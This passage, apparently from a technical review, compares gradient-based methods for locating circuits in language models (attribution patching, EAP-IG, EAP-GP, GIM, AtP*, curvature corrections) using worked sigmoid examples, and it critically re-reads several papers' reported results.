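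Zhang and colleagues tested SCA on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. They patched attention heads in the order of their scores and measured how quickly the metric changed. In GPT-2 small, SCA performed about as well as EAP and its variants on nine tasks. On the other three, it needed about 20 to 40 heads to close 80% of the gap, while the variants based on integrated gradients needed 5 to 15. In Pythia-160M, it matched them on six tasks and was slower or less steady on four. On the remaining two, both versions of Greater-Than, the measure was unstable for every method.

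On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten heads ranked highest by SCA all belong to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, as do the top ten from EAP with integrated gradients. Over the full ranking, SCA's average precision was 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP family. SCA ranked the name mover heads higher, but it missed heads earlier in the circuit that detect the repeated name.

The gradient patterns carry information that magnitude alone does not. Ranking heads by the magnitude of the same averaged gradients did worse than SCA on all twelve tasks in GPT-2 small. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that the gradient with respect to a connection's weight was a poor guide to a circuit. But the assumption about paraphrases holds better for some tasks than others. Gradients for paraphrases of the same prompt differed 13% as much as gradients for different prompts on one form of subject-verb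 agreement, and 81% as much on a task about the colours of objects.

SCA still requires some of the choices that corrupted prompts involve. Most of its losses compare a right answer with a wrong one, and someone has to write paraphrases that keep the meaning. Without a contrasting prompt, task-specific heads are also harder to separate from heads that are active on most text.

Zhang and colleagues address this partly by comparing the directions for the same unit across tasks. Nine units, mostly heads in the first three layers, had similar directions in most tasks. Two heads stood out for subject-verb agreement, but keeping only their directions also raised the logit difference on two pronoun tasks, which suggests the model reuses them. Two others stood out for comparing numbers. Zhang and colleagues say these had no significant effect on the other ten tasks, but their table shows a significant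 drop of 0.50 in the logit difference on IOI.

SCA returns a ranked list of units but not the edges between them. Two heads may have similar gradient patterns because one feeds the other, because both feed a third, or because they do the same job in parallel. To find out which, researchers would still have to trace or patch the connections between them.

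## Saturated components: small gradients where the effect is large

Researchers who test only the highest-scoring components will miss any whose effects the gradient underestimates. Saturation is a common cause. A function is saturated where it is almost flat, so a small change in its input has almost no effect, even though a large change would matter.

The sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, makes the error easy to calculate:

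$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad \sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big)$$

Suppose a component has the value 8 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is the sigmoid of that value. Patching lowers the metric from 0.9997 to 0.5, a change of about −0.50. The slope at 8 is only 0.000335, so attribution patching predicts a change of 0.000335 × (−8), or about −0.0027. The estimate is too small by a factor of almost 190.

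Taking the gradient from the corrupted run overestimates the change. The slope at 0 is 0.25, which predicts a change of −2.0, four times the true change and twice the sigmoid's entire range. If the component went from 8 to −8 instead, the sigmoid would be nearly flat at both ends. Either gradient would predict a change of about −0.005, but the true change would be almost −1.

Neurons saturate too. If a ReLU neuron's input is −1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, its output rises from 0 to 3, but the gradient at its clean input is zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each neuron's output instead of its input, because the metric is closer to linear in the output. The scores of earlier components still omit any effect they have through this neuron, since the gradient at its input remains zero.

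### Saturated attention

With two tokens, the attention weight on the first is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. A head with scores of 8 and 0 therefore gives the first token a weight of 0.9997, and the sigmoid example applies directly. For any number of tokens, with scores $a_j$ and weights $s_j$, the softmax has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1 - s_j), \qquad \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j} = -s_j s_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

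When one attention weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, the derivatives of the softmax are all close to 0. Gradients for the head's queries and keys pass through the softmax, so they almost vanish even when the prediction depends heavily on where the head attends. The gradient for the values does not pass through the softmax, so saturation does not shrink it. A traced subgraph can therefore include the source of the information a head copies but omit the components that determine where the head attends.

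Kramár and colleagues looked for this failure in the language model Pythia-12B. They used a pair of prompts, one asking which country Barcelona is in and the other asking the same about Beijing. They patched the queries, keys, values and head outputs at each token position, then compared the ranking by true effect with the ranking by attribution patching. Attribution patching ranked many components with large effects far too low, especially queries and keys. For many of these queries and keys, patching also changed the attention weights considerably, as we would expect if saturation were the cause.

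Their correction recomputes the attention weights and uses the gradient only for what comes afterwards. For a query, they combine its corrupted value with the clean keys, run the softmax again, and calculate

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(\text{attn}_{\text{patched}} - \text{attn}_{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial M}{\partial\, \text{attn}}$$

where attn is the vector of attention weights for that query. Suppose patching a query changes two weights from 0.9997 and 0.0003 to 0.5 each, and the metric has gradients of 3 and 1 with respect to them. The corrected estimate is about −0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = −1.0. The ordinary gradient would give about −0.005.

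A key affects the attention weights for every position that can attend to it, so its score adds up the changes over all those positions. Recomputing the weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues found a method that takes time proportional to the square. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

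On the Barcelona prompt, the correction removed many of the serious underestimates. It helped more than AtP\*'s other change, which deals with cancellation. The AtP\* paper recommends using this correction alone for attention components tested over many prompts. The experiments compared only the order of the scores, so they don't show how close the corrected estimates are to the true effect sizes.

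The correction also covers only the softmax directly after the patched query or key. If an earlier head changes a later head's query, the earlier head's gradient still passes back through the later head's saturated softmax. This may be one reason EAP gives low scores to the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which work by changing the queries of the name mover heads.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

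Integrated gradients deals with saturation more generally, by using gradients from the whole range between the two values. Let $f(a)$ be the metric as a function of one component's activation, and let $a(\alpha) = a' + \alpha(a - a')$ be the straight line from the corrupted activation $a'$ to the clean activation $a$. The total change in $f$ is the integral of its rate of change along the line, and the chain rule gives that rate:

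$$f(a) - f(a') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(a(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha = (a - a')^{\top} \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(a(\alpha)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The last integral is the average gradient along the line. Multiplying it by the difference in activation gives the exact change, and reversing the sign gives the patching effect. Attribution patching replaces this average with the gradient at one end of the line.

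For the sigmoid, the average slope between 0 and 8 is 0.4997 / 8, or about 0.0625. Multiplying by −8 gives −0.50, the full change. In practice, researchers have to estimate the average from a limited number of points, and the choice of points matters:

| Where the slope is taken | Predicted change |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.0027 |
| 0 | −2.00 |
| 0 and 8, averaged | −1.00 |
| 1.6, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4 and 8, averaged | −0.30 |
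| 0.8, 2.4, 4, 5.6 and 7.2, averaged | −0.50 |

The fourth row follows a common rule that divides the line into equal steps and includes the clean end but not the corrupted end. Here it misses the steepest point, at 0. The last row uses the same number of points but places them at the middle of each step. Hanna and colleagues note that the original work on integrated gradients recommends 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of the integral.

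### Interpolating inputs or activations

The derivation moves one component's activation and leaves everything else alone. Doing this for each component would take several runs per component, which removes the advantage over activation patching. Hanna and colleagues avoid this with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which blends the two prompts' token embeddings and runs the whole network on the blends. The score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

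$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = \big(z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}\big)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}\right|_{e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')}$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings and $m$ is the number of steps. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass and gives gradients for every edge. With $m = 1$, the method is the same as EAP.

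Because EAP-IG uses the same blends for every edge, its score may be wrong however many steps we take. Suppose a component's output is $z = \alpha^2$ when the input is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the clean prompt, and the metric is $z^2$. Both go from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to $z$ is $2\alpha^2$, which averages 2/3 over the path, so EAP-IG estimates the size of the change as 2/3 instead of 1. Interpolating $z$ itself would give exactly 1. Conductance would also give 1, because it multiplies each gradient by the change in $z$ at that step.

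Marks and colleagues' method for sparse feature circuits interpolates activations instead, one layer at a time. With five steps and the 24 blocks of GPT-2 small, it would take about 120 forward and backward passes, compared with five for EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues found the two methods' subgraphs about equally faithful.

EAP-IG was tested with five integration steps on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, Greater-Than, naming a capital's country, naming an object's category, and choosing a pronoun after a profession stereotyped as male or female. Scores were scaled so that 0 is the full model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on clean ones. On the capitals task, EAP-IG's subgraphs scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every size. On Greater-Than, the gain was about 0.1 for small subgraphs. The gain was also large on subject-verb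 agreement and object categories.

On IOI, though, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while subgraphs chosen using actual patching scores rose above 0.8, so averaging gradients does not remove every source of error. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG did better wherever the two methods clearly differed, but for these models Hanna and colleagues used only 100 examples per task and had no patching scores for comparison.

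EAP-IG finds better subgraphs than EAP, although its estimates are not uniformly better. Its scores correlated more strongly with patching scores than EAP's did on every task, with correlations above 0.8, but its average error was only slightly smaller on most tasks. Its edge ranking agreed with the patching ranking less well than EAP's did over all edges, and better only among roughly the top 50, which matter most for a small subgraph.

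Computing the integral exactly also seems to matter little in these experiments. On the three tasks where Hanna and colleagues varied the number of steps, three steps worked about as well as 50. Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts worked as well as EAP-IG on every task except agreement. In the sigmoid example, this average is twice the true effect, but it still gives the component a high score. When researchers only need to rank edges, finding a nonzero gradient somewhere may matter more than estimating the size of the effect accurately.

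### Choosing the path adaptively

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the gradients for one edge in the IOI task were close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. They argue that these saturated stretches make EAP-IG's scores unreliable. A flat stretch does not bias an exact integral, because it correctly adds almost nothing. For example, the sigmoid is nearly flat between 5 and 8, but its average slope still gives the full change. When the integral is approximated with only five points, however, each point on a flat stretch leaves one fewer for the steep part.

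EAP-GP chooses its points by following the network's own gradients. It starts from the clean activation, $\gamma_0$, and moves in the direction that most quickly brings the network's output $G$ towards its output with the corrupted activation $x'$ in place:

$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j} \big\| G(\gamma_j) - G(x') \big\|^2$$

The score is then the difference between the clean and corrupted activations multiplied by the average gradient at these points.

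This formula lacks the guarantee that integrated gradients has for a straight line. On a path with uneven steps or turns, an exact integral weights each gradient by the distance and direction of movement at that point, while EAP-GP weights all gradients equally. If we chose five points between 0 and 2 on the sigmoid, every slope would be above 0.1 and the formula would predict a drop of more than 0.8, compared with a true drop of 0.50. Each step also has length exactly 1, so the path may not end at the corrupted activation.

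The subgraphs nevertheless performed well. Zhang and colleagues used the same six tasks and five steps. With 97.5% of the edges removed from GPT-2 small, the subgraphs recovered these shares of the model's performance:

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 57% | 62% | 80% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 76% | 85% | 96% |
| Pronouns after professions | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Countries of capitals | 61% | 92% | 94% |
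| Object categories | 46% | 56% | 67% |
| Greater-Than | 96% | 99% | 99% |

EAP-GP's gains over EAP-IG depend on the size of the subgraph. On IOI, EAP-IG was slightly ahead when 99% of the edges were removed. The results for GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL are similar, with clear gains on object categories and small differences in either direction on several other tasks. Zhang and colleagues' statement that EAP-GP does better on all six tasks is therefore too general. Their two tables for Greater-Than also show different methods ahead at 97.5%.

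EAP-GP needs an extra forward and backward pass to find each point. On IOI it took 232.5 seconds, compared with 49.7 for EAP-IG and 12.6 for EAP. Zhang and colleagues did not compare EAP-GP's scores with activation patching, so its better subgraphs don't show that it estimates individual effects more accurately.

### Attention that moves to a similar token

A softmax can also give small gradients without being saturated. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe a head that splits its attention equally between two tokens with the same value. Removing one token's score moves its attention to the other, so the output stays the same unless both scores are removed.

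The softmax derivatives explain the small gradient. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the weight on token $k$. Combining the derivatives by the chain rule, and using the fact that the weights add up to 1, gives

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If token $j$ has nearly all the attention, every $s_k$ in the sum is close to zero, which is ordinary saturation. If several tokens share the attention and affect the metric equally, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are close to zero instead. In the second case, the small gradient is accurate for a change to a single score. Patching one key would also have almost no effect, so recomputing the attention weights for that key can't reveal a larger one.

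Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The exact counts depend on their thresholds. They considered only sets of attention weights that were important to the output, and counted a case when at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and similar gradients.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), aims to estimate the joint effect. It runs the network normally but changes the backward pass in three ways:

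- **Softmax.** It divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recomputes the weights before taking the softmax derivatives. This spreads the weights more evenly, so tokens with different values contribute more to the sum.
- **Normalisation.** It treats the divisor as a constant. Otherwise the gradient includes the way normalisation scales up the other components when one shrinks, which makes each component look less important.
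- **Products.** It halves the gradient where attention weights multiply values, where queries multiply keys, and at the corresponding product in MLP layers that have a gate.

To see what the first change does, take three tokens with scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, and let the metric be the head's output:

| Change to the scores | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| Set one of the high scores to 0 | −0.009 |
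| Set both to 0 | −0.324 |
| Set both to 0, estimated from ordinary weights | −0.036 |
| Set both to 0, estimated from flattened weights | −0.237 |

Flattening brings the estimate much closer to the joint effect, but much further from the effect of changing one score. Edin and colleagues also found that, in real language models, their modified gradients were closer than ordinary ones to the joint effect of removing the two largest scores. They chose the temperature by experimenting with one model and two datasets, and very high temperatures gave worse results.

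Halving the gradients corrects for double counting. If a query is 4 times an input and a key is 5 times the same input, an input of 3 gives a product of 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the gradient is 120, which predicts a change of 3 × 120 = 360. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180. But if we set only the query to zero, the ordinary gradient already predicts 180, and halving it gives 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse when a component affects one factor more than the other.

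GIM was tested on a benchmark of reasoning, arithmetic and IOI tasks, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. One measure averages the subgraph's performance relative to the full model over all subgraph sizes. GIM scored 2.13, EAP-IG 1.56 and EAP 0.93. A score above 1 means that the subgraphs outperform the full model, which can happen when they leave out components that lower the metric. The other measure is the distance from the full model's performance, where GIM and EAP-IG both scored 0.07 and EAP 0.08. GIM therefore seems better at finding components that support the answer, but no better at reproducing the model's behaviour. In a separate test on input tokens, GIM's softmax change usually contributed less than its other two changes.

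Edin and colleagues say that whether to estimate the joint effect depends on the causal question. If an earlier component changes both tokens' scores, its true effect includes the joint effect, but if it changes only one, GIM overestimates its effect. Because the number of routes grows quickly with depth, it is hard to know which scores a component will affect, so GIM assumes that all the interacting scores change together.

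### Baselines, blended inputs and cost

Even a perfectly averaged gradient measures an effect relative to the corrupted input. For a sigmoid with a clean value of 8, patching in a value of 4 changes the output by only −0.018, patching in 0 changes it by −0.50, and patching in −8 changes it by almost −1. Each result is correct for its own comparison. Activation patching depends on the baseline in the same way, so a better gradient estimate can't make up for a badly chosen corrupted prompt.

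EAP-IG takes gradients at points between the two inputs, but a blend halfway between the embeddings of "John" and "Sally" does not represent any word, and training did not determine how the network should respond to it. Two networks could agree on every real prompt but have different gradients on the blends, and EAP-IG could then rank their components differently. Interpolating activations has a similar weakness, because it combines a half-corrupted layer with the rest of a clean run. Activation patching also creates unusual combinations, but the network produced the patched activation on a real prompt. EAP-GP selects points for their effect on the output and does not require them to resemble activations from real prompts.

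Computing time limits how many points researchers can use. GIM needs about as much computation as EAP, while EAP-IG with five steps is about five times slower. That is usually practical, but Edin and colleagues report that integrated gradients took around half a day per dataset on one high-end GPU in their circuit experiments.

None of these methods guarantees that every component with a large effect gets a high score, so Kramár and colleagues suggest testing the components that rank too low to check individually. They patch random subsets of these components and, for each component, compare the average change in the metric between subsets that include it and subsets that don't. A statistical test gives an upper limit on the effects that the ranking could have missed. The test assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up. If two components can replace each other, their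 effect appears only in subsets that contain both.

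## Cancelling paths and downstream curvature

A gradient score can be far too small even when nothing is saturated. The gradient sums the effects of all paths from a component, so opposing effects can leave a small total, which a modest error in one path can then reduce to zero.

### Direct and indirect effects

A component's direct effect reaches the output through skip connections alone. Its indirect effect passes through at least one later attention or MLP block. Suppose that patching a component changes the metric by +3.0 directly and by −2.4 indirectly:

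| | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | +3.0 | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| Gradient estimate | +3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

The gradient estimates the direct effect well, because the only nonlinear step on that path is the final normalisation. The indirect effect also passes through softmaxes and activation functions, so its estimate is less accurate. If the component had no direct effect, overestimating the indirect effect by 25% would hardly matter, since the component would score −3.0 instead of −2.4. Here the same error makes the two estimates cancel, so the component scores zero, and a slightly larger error would give the score the wrong sign.

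Opposing effects like these can arise when later components compensate for a change, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Kramár and colleagues identify cancellation and saturation as separate causes of missed components, and the second of AtP\*'s two changes addresses cancellation.

### GradDrop

The method, called GradDrop, removes one layer's contribution to the gradient at a time:

1. Run the network on the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
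2. Choose a layer and run a backward pass in which the gradient at that layer's output is zero. Nothing then passes back through its attention and MLP blocks, but the gradient still crosses the layer along the skip connections.
3. Multiply the resulting gradient at each component by the difference in its activation.
4. Repeat for every layer, and combine the absolute values of the estimates:

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\big|$$

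Here $\hat{I}_\ell(n)$ is the estimate for component $n$ without layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The sum has $L$ terms, but the term for the component's own layer is always zero, so the formula divides by $L-1$. A component with only a direct effect therefore keeps its ordinary score.

Each estimate leaves out every path through the chosen layer's blocks. Suppose the network above has 36 layers, as Pythia-12B does, and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Removing that layer gives an estimate of 3.0, and removing any other layer gives zero. The score is 3.0 / 35, or about 0.09. The score would be the same if three layers each carried −1.0 of the indirect effect, because removing any one of them would give an estimate of 1.0.

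GradDrop gives the component a nonzero score, which moves it up the ranking and makes a researcher more likely to patch it, but the score does not match the true effect of 0.6. Other components' scores usually change little, because most effects depend on only a few later layers. If five of the 36 layers matter for a component, GradDrop gives it at least 30/35, or 86%, of its ordinary score.

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B, using the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing. To check that cancellation had caused the underestimates, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. In the example above, this ratio is 5. For the three most serious underestimates that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

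The two high ratios fit the explanation. The third neuron's ratio of 0 means it has no direct effect, so its indirect paths may have cancelled each other instead. Three neurons on one pair of prompts show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is.

GradDrop needs one extra backward pass for each layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the number. Its benefit shrinks when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt pair often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for single prompt pairs, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons tested over many prompts.

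### Cancellation within one activation

Effects can also oppose each other within a single activation vector. If we split the change in a component's activation into two orthogonal parts, $\delta = \delta_1 + \delta_2$, the attribution patching estimate splits in the same way:

$$\nabla M \cdot \delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta_1 + \nabla M \cdot \delta_2$$

A part can therefore have a larger estimated effect than the whole. If the whole contributes 0.6 and one part contributes 3.0, the rest must contribute −2.4.

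Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, apply this to methods that learn which part of an activation to patch. One such method, distributed alignment search, is often trained to make the patched output as close as possible to the other prompt's answer. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the direction it learned in the network's last state changed the output about three times as much as replacing the whole state. Changing only the training objective, to match the whole state's effect, removed most of the excess. A large effect from patching one direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction carries the concept, unless we also know what the rest of the activation does.

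### The error to second order

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error of attribution patching in general. Let $a$ be a component's clean activation, $\delta$ the change that patching makes, and $\varphi(t) = M(a + t\delta)$ the metric after a fraction $t$ of the change. The slope of $\varphi$ at the start is $\nabla M \cdot \delta$, and its second derivative there is $\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. Taylor's theorem then gives the full change at $t = 1$:

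$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \underbrace{\nabla M \cdot \delta}_{\text{attribution patching}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)}_{\text{error}}$$

The error is half the curvature along the direction of the patch, plus a remainder $\Phi$. The remainder is

$$\Phi(\delta) = \int_0^1 (1-t)\, \delta^{\top}\big[H(a+t\delta) - H(a)\big]\delta\, dt$$

so it depends on how much the curvature changes along the way. If the Hessian changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance, the remainder is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$.

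The earlier function $f(x,y) = e^x + (x-y)y$ shows how the curvature term can account for a cancelled effect. At $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, the two paths from $y$ have gradients of −0.5 and +0.5, so the total gradient is zero. Attribution patching predicts that moving $y$ to 0 changes nothing. The second derivative with respect to $y$ is −2 and the change in $y$ is −0.5, so the curvature term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times (-2) \times (-0.5)^2 = -0.25$$

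The output does fall by exactly 0.25, from $e + 0.25$ to $e$. The correction is exact because $f$ is quadratic in $y$, which leaves no remainder. In the example with direct and indirect effects, the missing 0.6 is likewise the sum of the curvature term and the remainder.

Doubling the size of a patch doubles the gradient term but quadruples the curvature term, so larger changes tend to have larger relative errors. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median relative error of 4.1% for attention heads and 45.4% for the whole residual stream. For learned features in two layers of GPT-2 small, the correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was at least 0.9996. Curvature matters much less for graphs of small features than for graphs of whole layers, at least on the IOI prompts they used.

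### Correcting for curvature

A Hessian has $d^2$ entries for an activation with $d$ values, so computing it in full would be slow. The correction needs only the product $H\delta$, which automatic differentiation can compute in two steps. First, a backward pass gives the gradient $g = \nabla M$. Then a second pass differentiates the single number $g \cdot \delta$ with respect to the activation, which gives $H\delta$. The correction is half the dot product of $H\delta$ and $\delta$. In the example, $g \cdot \delta = -0.5(1 - 2y)$, whose derivative is 1, so the correction is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times (-0.5) = -0.25$.

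Zhang and Wang also use this product for a reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla M \cdot \delta|}$$

A score near zero suggests that attribution patching is accurate. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. When the estimate is zero, as in the cancellation examples, the score is treated as infinite.

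Both the correction and the score describe the curvature at the starting point, and this can be misleading when a patch is large. Three moves along the sigmoid function show how:

| Move | True change | Gradient | Gradient and curvature | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | −0.50 | −0.003 | −0.013 | 4.0 |
| 0 to 8 | +0.50 | +2.00 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 2 to −6 | −0.88 | −0.84 | −3.40 | 3.0 |

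When the move starts in the saturated region, the score correctly flags a problem, but the corrected estimate is still far too small. In the next row, the score is zero because the sigmoid has no curvature at 0, yet the estimate is four times too large. In the last row, the gradient estimate happens to be accurate, and the correction makes it much worse.

The remedy for large patches is to divide the change into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each one:

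$$\hat{\Delta} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1}) \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad a_{k-1} = a + \frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

Each step's remainder is smaller by a factor of $K^3$, and there are $K$ steps, so the total error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$. For the move from 8 to 0, five steps give −0.48, while the gradients alone at the same five points would give −0.30.

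However, this accuracy doesn't require second derivatives. Averaging the gradient at the midpoints of the five steps gives −0.50, with half as many backward passes. The midpoint rule's error also shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$, and under the same assumption about the Hessian, its maximum error is a quarter as large. This may help explain why, with ten backward passes for each method, Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between their five-step correction and integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks. Their correction did better on the other two.

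### Measured errors

Zhang and Wang measured each method's error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The factual tasks ask for facts such as the location of a landmark:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
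| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Greater-Than | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

On IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, one step removes 57% of the error and five steps remove 82%. In Pythia-410M, however, the error more than doubles after one step. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to patches that are too large for the second-order approximation, as in the last sigmoid example.

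The paper's text gives larger improvements than this table. It describes the one-step correction as reducing the top-five error for attention heads by 72% to 90%, but in the appendix those percentages are the reduction in the median error over all heads and prompts. A typical head has a small effect and a small error, which is easier to correct. For the heads with the largest effects, which matter most for finding a circuit, the table shows reductions of 5% to 60%, except in Pythia-410M, where the error increases.

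The remaining errors also suggest that curvature is only part of the problem. Zhang and Wang's version of integrated gradients moves one head at a time, so with enough points it should give exactly the activation patching effect. But on IOI in Pythia-410M, its error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35. On the factual task in Gemma-2-2B, its error with ten points was 40.57%, almost the same as the five-step correction's. An error that doesn't shrink as points are added must come mostly from something other than curvature, perhaps because the gradient scores and the patching runs measure different things.

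The compute comparison is also unclear. Zhang and Wang say that integrated gradients with ten points would take about 25 GPU-days per task in Llama-3.1-8B, which they consider infeasible. But by their count, the five-step correction also needs ten backward passes per head. It can be faster only if each pass covers many heads, and their appendix does describe computing the corrections for all heads together.

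Using one Hessian-vector product to correct all components at once would change the result. Suppose the metric is $uv$ and patching changes both components from 1 to 0. Patching $u$ alone lowers the metric by 1, as the gradient predicts, so $u$ needs no correction. But the entry for $u$ in a joint Hessian-vector product includes its interaction with $v$, which adds a correction of +0.5 and changes the estimate from −1 to −0.5. Zhang and Wang avoided this in their whole-subgraph tests by correcting each edge separately. If they used the shortcut on Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected scores mix each head's own effect with its interactions with other heads.

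### Finding the unreliable scores

The reliability score is meant to save computation by showing which components need correcting. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang tested how well it identified attention heads and neurons whose estimates were wrong by more than 50%. A badly estimated component had a higher score than a well-estimated one in 70% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With a cut-off of 0.3, the score flagged 89% of the badly estimated components, but only 36% of the flagged components were badly estimated.

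Most of the mistakes seem to involve components that have little effect. When Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, the score ranked a bad estimate above a good one in more than 97% of pairs in each of the remaining groups.

The cut-off determines how much of the improvement remains. On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting only components above a cut-off of 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement for 28% of the computation. With a cut-off of 0.3, correcting 7% to 19% of the components in three larger models reduced the median error by 10% to 30%, while correcting all of them reduced it by 72% to 90%.

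Attention head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which Zhang and Wang write as L4H11, shows what a correction can change. Averaged over 50 IOI prompts, its scores were:

| | Effect | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| One-step correction | 0.404 | 12 |

Its reliability score is (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32, well above the cut-off. A researcher who kept the top 26 heads, the number in Wang and colleagues' circuit, would have missed this head with attribution patching but included it after the correction, even though the corrected score is still only about half the true effect.

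L4H11 accounts for most of the correction's improvement on the task. Attribution patching found 14 of the true top 15 heads, 19 of the top 20 and 25 of the top 26, while the correction found all the heads in each set. The missing head must be L4H11 each time, because it belongs in all three sets and attribution patching ranks it 27th. The ranking as a whole barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after.

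The gains on Greater-Than depended less on one head. Averaged across prompts, attribution patching found 70.1% of the five most important heads in GPT-2 small, and the five-step correction found 83.2%.

### Where the curvature arises

Zhang and Wang claim more broadly that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that corrections based on the patched component itself therefore can't work. They compared the curvature of the metric with respect to a neuron's input, $z$, with the curvature of the neuron's activation function, $f''(z)$. Across three models, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.04), and corrections based on $f''(z)$ gave errors above 750%.

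The comparison leaves out a factor, though. If $M(f(z))$ is the metric as a function of the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 M}{dz^2} = M''\big(f(z)\big)\, f'(z)^2 + M'\big(f(z)\big)\, f''(z)$$

The activation function's curvature, $f''(z)$, is multiplied by $M'$, the gradient at the neuron's output, before it affects the metric. Because $M'$ varies greatly between neurons, $f''(z)$ alone would be a poor guide even if all the curvature came from the activation function.

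Their own measurements suggest that, for neurons, much of the error comes from approximating the activation function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they scored neurons by their inputs, but only 4.3% when they scored them by their outputs. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. The main difference is that scoring by outputs uses the true change in the activation function's result instead of approximating it. Scoring the output, as Kramár and colleagues do, therefore removes most of the error without second derivatives. Adding the curvature correction to the output scores reduced the remaining error by only 2% to 7%.

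The claim holds better for attention heads. A head's output goes through a linear projection into the residual stream, so any curvature has to come from later layers. A correction therefore has to take those layers into account.

### GIM on single components

In the same tests, GIM, the modified backward pass from Edin and colleagues, had a higher error on the top five heads than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error rose from 18.07% to 54.71%. The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where the error fell from 44.06% to 41.35%, although GIM found slightly fewer of the most important heads.

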